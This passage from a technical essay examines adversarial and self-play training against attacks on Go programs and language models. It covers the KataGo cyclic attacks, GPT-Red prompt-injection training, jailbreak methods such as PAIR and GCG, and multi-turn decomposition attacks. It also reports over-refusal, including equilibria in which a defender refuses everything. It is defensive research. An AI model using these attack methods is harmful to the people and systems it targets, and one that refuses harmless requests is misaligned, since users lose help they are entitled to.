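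The program's training data kept games from every earlier round. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but they think it helped the program remember its defences. The adversaries trained for much longer, so their data from one round left their training window during the next. They usually still beat older versions of the program, although responding only to the latest opponent can cause endless cycling, as in the earlier two-type game.

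Each new version of the program soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. With at least 16 visits, it typically beat all the earlier adversaries too. But the ninth adversary, which no version had trained against, won 42% of its games against the final version at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries without access to the intermediate versions of the program. The first won 81% of its games at 512 visits and the second won 91%, but at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%. In a sample game on the project page, *Iterated adversarial training*, the first adversary spends over 100 moves surrounding a chain. The program could still have saved the chain at move 222, but it made a fatal mistake there.

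The adversaries in all nine rounds and the two new adversaries used cyclic attacks, which varied in the size and position of the chain and the shape of the group inside it. A person who can beat one variant can almost certainly beat them all, but the program's defences didn't carry over smoothly from one to the next. This resembles the earlier example with N prompts, in which each fix covers only a small share of the remaining attacks.

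### What a trained adversary measures

Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, so the result of any particular opponent gives only a lower bound. Calculating it exactly requires going through the whole game tree, which is impossible in large games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead trains an opponent with search and reinforcement learning and uses its result as an estimate. The estimate converged to the true exploitability in small games, but nobody can check how far below the true value it lies in a large game.

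If each side plays black equally often, Go is symmetric and its value is 1/2, counting a win as 1. We can therefore subtract 0.5 from an opponent's win rate to get a lower bound on the final program's exploitability:

| Opponent | Program's visits | Opponent's win rate | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second new adversary | 512 | 91% | 0.41 |
| First new adversary | 512 | 81% | 0.31 |
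| Original KataGo network | 4,096 | 66% | 0.16 |
| Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 0.09 |
| Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 0 |

The 42% result doesn't prove any exploitability in this sense, because a copy of the program would win half its games. It still shows a serious weakness, since the adversary wins by exploiting mistakes an amateur would avoid. At 4,096 visits, the strongest opponent in the table is the original KataGo network with the same amount of search as the program. This suggests the hardened program lost some of its ordinary playing strength.

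Adversaries can also fail because their own training went badly. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions of the program they were trained to beat, so those versions looked robust. The ninth adversary then beat every version, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the three weaker adversaries probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

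More training might also turn a weak adversary into a strong one. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found an attack that worked even when KataGo searched deeply. The first new adversary had stopped improving when its training ended, but Tseng and colleagues note that its curve fits either a permanent plateau or a later jump.

### The cost of finding attacks

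Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to train the program.

| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |

Attackers could still beat the final program with a small fraction of its training compute. The first new adversary used 1,401 GPU-days, under 5% of the final program's 28,296. That total includes 21,681 GPU-days for the original KataGo network and the compute for all the adversaries used in training. The same attack used about five times as much compute as the defence, which took 282 GPU-days.

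These compute requirements led Tseng and colleagues to suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program. Learning to resist a known attack takes little compute, and finding new ones is the bottleneck, so they recommend developing ways to train varied adversaries with less compute. Their experiment doesn't show how large the collection would have to be. If the adversaries kept finding small variations on the cyclic attack, even a large collection could leave out other kinds of attack.

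KataGo's developer had already tried a different way of collecting attacks. From December 2022, a small share of the program's training games started from positions typical of the cyclic attack, and the developer added more as people found new ones. Researchers then trained new adversaries against successive versions:

| KataGo version | New adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's compute as a share of KataGo's |
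|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 9% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on positions from the adversary that won 65% of its games against the previous version, and that adversary's win rate fell to 3%. A new adversary, made by training an older one for another 293 GPU-days, then won 75% of its games. The rising win rates after May 2023 don't prove that KataGo became easier to exploit, because the adversaries and their training methods also changed.

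Using a different type of neural network didn't solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They report that separate work found a hybrid network more robust but still vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

### Rounds of safety training for language models

Ge and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment, MART, for four rounds. They measured the share of unsafe answers on two fixed sets of adversarial prompts and on the new prompts the attacker wrote in each round.

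| Test prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval, similar to the training prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless, from another source | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

In round 2, the unsafe share fell by a third on both fixed sets but rose slightly on the attacker's new prompts. A developer who looked only at the fixed sets would have missed that the attacker had adapted.

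Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because the model answered most new attacks appropriately, which made it hard to collect enough training data for another round. They suspected that further improvement would need other attack methods or human red-teamers. The experiment therefore ended because of the attacker's limits, and the model may still have had many weaknesses.

The reward model that scored safety on these tests had also selected the training data. Unsafe answers on SafeEval fell by 85% according to the reward model, but by only 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%, according to human annotators.

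More recent experiments also show large early gains. *EvoDefense* (2026) tested a defence after 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds, and most of the improvement came by round 2. For one model, the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites prompts in response to refusals, fell from 8.1% to 2.8%. The same model did no better against another attack, AutoDAN-turbo, in round 2 and did worse in round 5, when the attack's success rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%.

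Whether the attacker adapts to the new model can matter more than the number of rounds. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained a defender on attacks that another model had discovered without examples of known jailbreaks. None of the PAIR prompts transferred from other models worked on this defender. When PAIR could adapt to the defender's refusals, the average harmfulness score fell by only 20% to 28%, compared with 43% on average across five types of attack. A different judge scored the transferred prompts, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the pattern matches the one in Go.

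Even a very large number of failed attacks doesn't rule out a successful one. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) stopped training one model when none of 227,944 attempts succeeded on the training set of harmful requests. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for that mix of attacks would very probably be below about 0.0013%. The figure wouldn't apply to an attacker who used a different method.

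### Twenty rounds with human attackers

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran a much longer experiment with people as the attackers. The model's task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. In each of 20 rounds, crowd workers wrote 550 sentences about ten paragraphs and earned a bonus for fooling the current model. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers retrained the model on everything collected so far. Two comparison groups wrote the same number of sentences, one with no model to fool and the other with a model that never changed.

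After four rounds, the most accurate model was the one trained on ordinary, non-adversarial sentences, so a developer who stopped there would have chosen that method. By round 20, however, the best model was the one trained on sentences meant to fool its own latest version. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences on a separate test written by experts.

The workers also fooled the updated model less often over time, while their success against the fixed model stayed roughly constant. Wallace and colleagues stopped at round 20 because accuracy on their validation data was levelling off. The best model had then trained on about 700 examples for each paragraph, but it answered only 84.4% of the expert test correctly, compared with 93.2% for people. The adversarial data gave no clear advantage on two public tests from other sources.

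### Why collecting failures can stall

In Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, a mathematical model explains how progress might stop even when the attackers do their job perfectly. Each round has three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of the current training data.
2. Annotators find all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
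3. The next training set gives equal weight to the original data and to the errors from each round so far.

The final system takes a majority vote of all the classifiers. Shirali and colleagues assume that some classifier could get every input right.

If ε is zero, no classifier repeats an earlier one's mistake, so each input fools at most one classifier and a majority vote of any three is always right. For any error level α, at most 1/α classifiers can be wrong on more than α of all inputs, so no more than 100 can have an error above 1%. This limit holds for any number of rounds, but the latest classifier could still have a high error.

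Suppose ε is 5% and the original data match the real inputs. The first classifier is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. Half of the second training set consists of those errors, so the second classifier can get at most 10% of those errors wrong. The first two classifiers are therefore both wrong on at most 0.5% of inputs. By the same reasoning for the third classifier, a vote of all three is wrong on at most 6ε², or 1.5%, of inputs.

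Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds from three upward, the vote is in some cases wrong on at least ε²/8 of inputs, no matter how the developers weight the votes or the training data. With ε at 5%, that is about 0.03%. The theorem allows the error to fall from 1.5% to 0.03% after round 3, but it means that more rounds can't be guaranteed to bring the error to zero.

The stall occurs because the error target stays fixed at 5% while each round's errors make up a smaller share of the training set as rounds are added. Once the set has 20 equal parts, a classifier can get one whole part wrong and still meet the target. It can therefore forget what it learned from an early round, even though that round's errors remain in its training data.

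Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on image and text data, keeping only examples that a base classifier had labelled correctly. The vote's error levelled off above zero, and runs that started well tended to stay ahead.

In practice, ε may change. Wallace and colleagues' model received hundreds of new examples per round, which could have reduced its error on the whole collection. Their continued progress after four rounds therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and gives no guarantee for typical cases.

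A more complicated arrangement gives a better guarantee. If developers organise nine rounds into three groups of three, take a vote within each group and then take a vote among the three results, the error is of order ε³. Shirali and colleagues proved that no better order is possible for this arrangement.

Unreliable labels can make the ordinary process worse. If more than a fraction ε of inputs have random labels, no classifier can do well on them, so annotators keep returning these inputs as errors, and they soon make up a substantial part of the training data. Red-teaming could have the same problem with prompts on which graders disagree about the safe answer.

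These results concern average error, so exploitability can stay high until the last errors are gone, as in the earlier example with N prompts.

### Fitting an exponent to a few rounds

To compare any of these experiments with fictitious play, we would need to estimate how quickly the gap shrinks. MART allows a simple test because it has the clearest sequence of results. Fitting a power law to its four SafeEval results after training gives an exponent of 0.87. An exponential curve in which the unsafe share falls by a third each round fits equally well, and both curves explain about 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the unsafe share.

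The power law predicts that reducing unsafe answers to 1% would take 25 rounds and reaching 0.1% would take about 345. The exponential curve predicts 8 and 14 rounds.

The exponent also depends on several choices that have nothing to do with how fast the model improves:

| Data from MART | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| SafeEval, rounds 1 to 4 | 0.87 |
| The same, counting the original model as round 1 | 1.19 |
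| The same four rounds, after subtracting a floor of 2.1% | 1.18 |
| Anthropic Harmless, rounds 1 to 4 | 0.59 |

The choice of floor matters because convergence theorems describe the distance from the value of the game, which nobody knows for a language model. The 2.1% floor is the share of unsafe responses from Llama 2-Chat, the best comparison model on SafeEval, and a different floor would give a different exponent. The measurements are also coarse, since SafeEval has 752 prompts and the improvement from round 3 to round 4 amounts to eight of them.

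Longer experiments would help, but perhaps not enough. The encyclopedia article *Power law* reports a rule of thumb that a candidate power law should cover at least two orders of magnitude, which here means at least 100 rounds. Even the 20 rounds in Wallace and colleagues' study cover only 1.3 orders of magnitude. Stumpf and Porter's *Critical Truths About Power Laws*, a wider review of the sciences, concluded that most reported power laws lack statistical support.

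A short run can mislead even without measurement error. In the attacker-defender game at the start of this discussion, the gap is exactly 2/t from round 3 to round 14. Someone who measured only those twelve rounds would find a perfect fit with an exponent of 1, although the long-run exponent is 1/2.

Attackers also change between rounds, so a fall in attack success may mean that the defender improved or that the attacker became worse at finding weaknesses. In Go, the program's exploitability would have appeared to drop and then rise again if measured with the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries. In Tava's 24-iteration study, the language-model attacker's average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418, and the attacks' openings became more alike. The success rates from the first and last iterations therefore measure resistance to different kinds of attack.

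Rounds also differ in how much compute they use. In the Go experiment, total compute grew by a factor of 18 from round 1 to round 9, and defence compute grew by a factor of 4.6. If the gap had fallen with an exponent of 1/2 in the number of rounds, the same fall would give an exponent of about 0.38 in total compute and 0.72 in defence compute.

Studies of larger sets of models avoid this problem by measuring compute directly. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 examples in each round of adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to become robust. At every model size they studied, attackers gained the advantage when both sides doubled their compute. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as spotting spam, so these trends may not hold for chatbots.

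*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) used data from the same research to estimate exponents for the defence compute needed to bring attack success below 10%. The training runs had 60 rounds for the smallest model and only 5 for the largest, so that each model used a similar amount of compute. The attack used in training also grew stronger, from 8 search steps to 64. A fitted compute exponent can be useful for planning, but it isn't a rate per round. The exponent also depends on the attack. When the models trained against random strings of text instead, none reached the 10% target.

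A better test would be to save the model after every round, then train new attackers against each saved version with the same compute and several different starting points. Tseng and colleagues did part of this by playing every adversary against every version of the program. Equal attack budgets would make the lower bounds on exploitability easier to compare, though they wouldn't reveal its true value. At the Go study's average of 568 GPU-days per adversary, training three new attackers for each of 100 rounds would take about 170,000 GPU-days, six times the compute used for the final program's entire training.

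## Continuous self-play between language models

Teams in industry and research still commonly find attacks first and retrain afterwards, according to *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection. Several groups have instead trained the attacker and defender together by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Both models change after every batch of conversations, so there are no separate rounds to count. Developers instead decide how many gradient steps or how much compute to use.

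The convergence theorems don't provide a way to convert between red-team rounds and training updates. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 updates into four rounds, and the gap after t steps is exactly t^(-1/2). The final gap would be 0.5 if each round counts as a step and about 0.03 if each update does. Neither figure is a valid prediction, because the formula assumes that each step adds a best response, and one small update to a network is far from a best response.

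### Small simultaneous steps

Small steps can even move the players away from equilibrium. In the original two-type game, let p be the probability that the defender prepares for role-play and q the probability that the attacker uses it. At each step, both players adjust their probabilities in the direction that improves their own payoff:

- p becomes p + 0.05(2q − 1);
- q becomes q − 0.05(2p − 1).

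If p starts at 0.6 and q at 0.5, the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and moves 0.5% further away with each step. After 140 steps, the gap for the current strategies has grown from 0.10 to 0.23, while the gap for the average strategies is only 0.02. As in fictitious play, the average strategy can do well while the latest one does badly.

Language-model training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, such as the model before training. We can add a similar penalty to the example by subtracting 0.2(p − 0.6) and 0.2(q − 0.5) from the slopes that drive the players' updates, which pulls p and q back towards their starting values. Play then spirals inwards, but it settles at a gap of about 0.01 instead of zero because the penalty changes the game's payoffs.

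Paulus and colleagues use this kind of penalty in their method, AdvGame. They show that their game has a unique equilibrium if the players can adjust the probability of every prompt and response separately. A real network can't do this, and the result gives no convergence rate.

### GPT-Red

The largest published example is GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. Each iteration works as follows:

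1. The system selects a task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may insert content, such as one search result.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for achieving the harmful goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the original task.
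5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards are often not exact opposites, since a defender can resist the attack and still fail its task. Robinson's theorem therefore doesn't automatically apply.

Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in smaller runs, with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The defender's robustness on held-out tests still rose almost steadily, and it rose faster and ended higher than when the defender trained against fixed attackers.

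They also tested attackers from different points in training against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers almost always did better against every defender, and early attackers did poorly against all of them. This is evidence against a cycle in which a defender forgets an old attack and has to relearn it. The results look more like the earlier example with N prompts, in which each fix lasts and the attacker has to find something new.

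If progress accumulates this way, the latest defender is a better choice than an average of past ones. Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time when both models come from the same point in training, and its success rate rises by 5 percentage points for each checkpoint the attacker is ahead. With ten checkpoints, the latest attacker beats the latest defender 50% of the time, but a defender chosen at random from all ten 72.5% of the time. A convergence rate for the average would then badly underestimate the latest model's performance.

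However, both sides in this comparison came from the same training process. The Go adversaries also usually beat older versions of the program, and new adversaries still found weaknesses in the final one.

An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used several defenders with different strengths. In one test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

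For the full run, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker, GPT-Red, against a set of past models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, as it had done with earlier versions of the attacker for each production model since GPT-5.2. Each release is therefore still a kind of red-team round, even though the attacker trains continuously.

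GPT-5.6 was much more robust than its predecessors, but the size of the improvement depended on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | Attack success below 4% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Robustness from above 50% to 89%, depending on the test set |
| One class of direct attack that imitates the model's own reasoning | Robustness of 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

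Wallace and colleagues made the held-out tests deliberately difficult. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded one dataset from each domain, and all agentic coding tasks, from the robustness training. Some errors in these tests come from ambiguous or mislabelled cases, so even a perfect model might not score 100%.

The test that produced the result below 4% used no protections outside the model, which makes it harder for the model than an attack on a deployed product. But GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks. A test equivalent to the Go study's hardest one would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6.

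Few developers could afford a run of this size. *SecPO* (2026) explains that adversarial training is expensive because every training step requires a new attack on the latest model, and searching through possible texts is slow. It also states that nobody had reported success with this approach against prompt injection, but GPT-Red is a counterexample from three months earlier.

### Four smaller systems

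Other groups have tried similar methods on models small enough for academic budgets. AdvGame limited training to 1,000 steps or 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, which is at most 32 GPU-days. Each step used 32 starting requests, with two attacks per request and two responses per attack, so 1,000 steps would produce 64,000 attacks and 128,000 responses.

The table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam (from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*), *MAGIC*, and safety self-play, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*.

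| System | Attacker and defender | Updates | Safety rewards | Harmless requests in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One shared model | Together | Opposed | Half |
| AdvGame | Separate models | Together | Not fully opposed | Yes |
| MAGIC | Separate models | One side at a time | Opposed | Half |
| Safety self-play | One shared model | Together | Opposed | None |

Of the four, only MAGIC still has rounds.

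AdvGame uses a different reward because Paulus and colleagues think a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to deflect a harmful request. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful.

By contrast, *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a system for agents that use tools, gives its attacker the negative of the defender's average reward, which combines safety and usefulness. This satisfies the zero-sum condition, but it also rewards attacks that only disrupt the agent's work. That is a flaw only if the developer doesn't want protection from such attacks.

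All four papers tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, against the PAIR attack:

| System | Attack success before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 30.5% | 18.5% | 39% |
| AdvGame | 45.0% | 7.2% | 84% |
| MAGIC | 44.4% | 25.3% | 43% |
| Safety self-play | 80.4% | 2.4% | 97% |

These figures don't establish a ranking. The success rate before training ranges from 30.5% to 80.4% for the same model and named attack, so the test conditions must have differed considerably. Other groups also found smaller benefits from Self-RedTeam than its own paper did, with relative reductions of 17% in the AdvGame tests and 28% in the MAGIC tests.

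Comparisons within each paper are more informative, and three of these comparisons tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. In AdvGame, training against a fixed attacker rather than one that kept learning raised attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, from 8.5% to 16.6%. On HarmBench, another standard test, it made almost no difference (4.7% and 5.1%).

In MAGIC, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded less often against a defender trained against a fixed attacker (12.7%) than against one trained with the full method, in which the attacker adapts (19.8%). But the defender trained against the fixed attacker complied with only 81% of the harmless requests in another test, compared with 94.5% for the full method. Training against an adaptive attacker may therefore have helped mainly by improving the defender's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

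In the Self-RedTeam experiments, a defender that trained on fixed attacks quickly reached almost perfect safety on its training prompts. But WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% after self-play. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone, not counting an additional phase on ordinary instructions.

Even these results depend on which attacks the researchers try. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that strong attacks which adapt to a defence can get past it. AdvGame's results fit this pattern. Ready-made HarmBench attacks succeeded against its defender 4.7% of the time, compared with 7.2% for PAIR and 25.3% for GCG, which uses the model's gradients to construct unreadable strings. Paulus and colleagues had trained the defender only against readable attacks.

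### How much of the past to keep

In fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's whole history. In ARLAS, the 2025 method for web agents described earlier, only the defender trains against all of its past opponents. GPT-Red's full run trained the attacker against past defenders, but used a selection of models instead of every checkpoint.

Safety self-play stores individual failures. If the model, acting as the defender, gives a response that scores too low, the system adds the attack to a pool. It also stores harmful goals for which the model failed to write an effective attack. To decide which cases to replay, it calculates a priority for each one:

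priority = (1 − r) + c√(ln N/(n + 1)).

Here r is the model's latest reward on the case, n is how many times the system has replayed it, N is the number of cases in the pool, and c controls how strongly the system favours rarely replayed cases. With c = 1 and 1,000 cases, a complete failure that the system has replayed nine times has a priority of 1.8. A less serious failure with a reward of 0.4 has a priority of 3.2 if the system has never replayed it.

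Once the model's reward on a case is high enough, the system removes that case from the pool. This saves compute, but it departs from fictitious play, which never discards an attack. If later training undid the fix, the pool would no longer contain the attack that could reveal the regression, so the attacker would have to find that attack again.

AdvGame has a shorter memory. It generates attacks and responses with a moving average of each model's parameters instead of the latest version. Without this averaging, attack success rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak, a much larger change than keeping the attacker fixed produced. Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaging prevents the models from overfitting to recent changes.

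The moving average resembles fictitious play because each player faces a smoothed version of its opponent. However, averaging the parameters of two networks isn't the same as choosing between the networks at random. The moving average also discounts older versions at a constant rate, which seemed to make performance level off in Heinrich and Silver's experiments.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam and safety self-play use the same parameters for the attacker and the defender. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) argues that this can weaken the competition between the two roles. When the model resists one of its own attacks, training makes the safe response more likely and that attack less likely. The model can therefore become self-consistent, producing attacks that it can already resist, without becoming robust to other attackers.

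We can separate the two effects of an update. Let g_D be the direction in parameter space that improves the model's defence, and g_A the direction that improves its attacks. After a small step of size η along g_D, the defender's payoff changes by approximately

η(|g_D|² − g_A · g_D).

The first term is the improvement in defence, and the second is the effect of the same update on the attacks. If the two directions conflict, g_A · g_D is negative and the attacks become weaker, so the payoff rises by more than the defence has improved. If the directions agree, the attacks also become stronger, and the payoff rises by less. A rising defence reward could therefore come from a better defender, a worse attacker or both.

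This shows that sharing parameters can hide a lack of progress, but not how often it does. Self-RedTeam's attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which used one tactic in 86% of its attacks. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's. But varied attacks aren't necessarily strong, so the more relevant test is how well the attacks work on other models.

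La Malfa and colleagues ran such a test with Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, a method that freezes the original model and trains a separate set of small additional matrices for each role. On Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, its attackers had success rates around 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's when each faced the other method's defender, and around 15% higher against the original model. Its defenders improved most clearly at the smaller sizes and were competitive at 14 billion parameters.

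The comparison supports separate roles, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because Self-RedTeam updated the whole model, while the new method trained up to 100 times fewer parameters and left the original ones unchanged. Some of the difference could come from that restriction.

### Equilibria that refuse everything

La Malfa and colleagues also object that an equilibrium can be useless. If a refusal earns 0, as in the Self-RedTeam theorem, and the attacker sends only prompts for which no response earns more, then refusing everything is a best response. The attacker can't reduce the payoff any further, so neither player has a reason to change.

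An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well, can also be at equilibrium with the same payoff. The duality gap is zero in both cases, so a developer who measured it perfectly still couldn't tell which model training had produced.

The reference model might influence which equilibrium training reaches. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested this in small games with known solutions. When several equilibria had the same value, the reference determined which one the players reached. Which equilibrium they reached made no difference against a perfect opponent, but it did against fixed opponents who played imperfectly. Ordinary users resemble these imperfect opponents because they aren't trying to minimise the model's reward, so the choice of reference could matter a great deal to them.

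The full Self-RedTeam reward discourages blanket refusal by penalising the defender for refusing harmless requests. A separate reward encourages the attacker to preserve the intent of each starting request. As long as the defender can recognise some harmless requests, it can earn more reward by answering them than by refusing everything.

This mostly worked for the Qwen models, which still complied with about 97% of harmless requests written to look suspicious. It worked less well for a Llama model whose original safety training had been removed. That model's compliance fell from 99% to 81%. Safety self-play has no equivalent protection in its reward, because all its training goals are harmful and a refusal earns the highest defence score.

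Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, who co-wrote Self-RedTeam, later worked with its critics on *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen et al., 2026). The later paper proves that always refusing is optimal in a game that contains only malicious requests. It proposes instead to consider only defenders that never give a harmful response, and to choose the one that is most helpful in the worst case.

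The joint paper also adopts separate parameters for the two roles. It studies attackers who divide a harmful task into innocent-looking requests over several turns. For the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B, the main run took 65 steps, and the results on held-out tasks were as follows:

| Attacker | Defender | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 17.0% |
| Trained | Original | 29.0% |
| Original | Trained | 7.7% |

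The safer defender was also somewhat less helpful. On harmless WildJailbreak requests, its refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 6.7%, and a Gemma model's rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

*Reflections and Fragments* also gives a lower bound on testing. Suppose a defender remembers N earlier pieces of a conversation and wants to know whether a new request completes a harmful combination with any subset of them. If it can only query a black box on one combination at a time, it may need 2^N queries. If adding pieces can never make a harmful combination harmless, one query on all of them together is enough.

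### No measured convergence rate

The papers on GPT-Red, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC don't report a duality gap or a convergence rate. *Reflections and Fragments* leaves convergence guarantees for self-play over several turns to future work. The closest measurement for language models is still by Ma and colleagues, who estimated exploitability within their two populations over 15 rounds.

*MAGIC* infers that its game reached an equilibrium by comparing results between attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training. As training continued, the results became more stable and it became harder for the attacker to improve. But AutoDAN-turbo, an attack from outside the training process, succeeded against the defender 54.7% of the time. If resisting an attack scores 1 and failing scores 0, and a perfect defender could resist every attack in that test, the defender's exploitability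 is at least 0.547. The stable results show only that this attacker and this defender had stopped improving against each other.

Continuous training makes a rate easier to measure in one respect, because developers can save the model at any point. The test suggested earlier trains new attackers with equal compute against each saved model. If each saved model had trained with twice as much compute as the one before, eight models would cover a 128-fold range of training compute. A curve fitted to the results would describe progress per unit of compute instead of per round.
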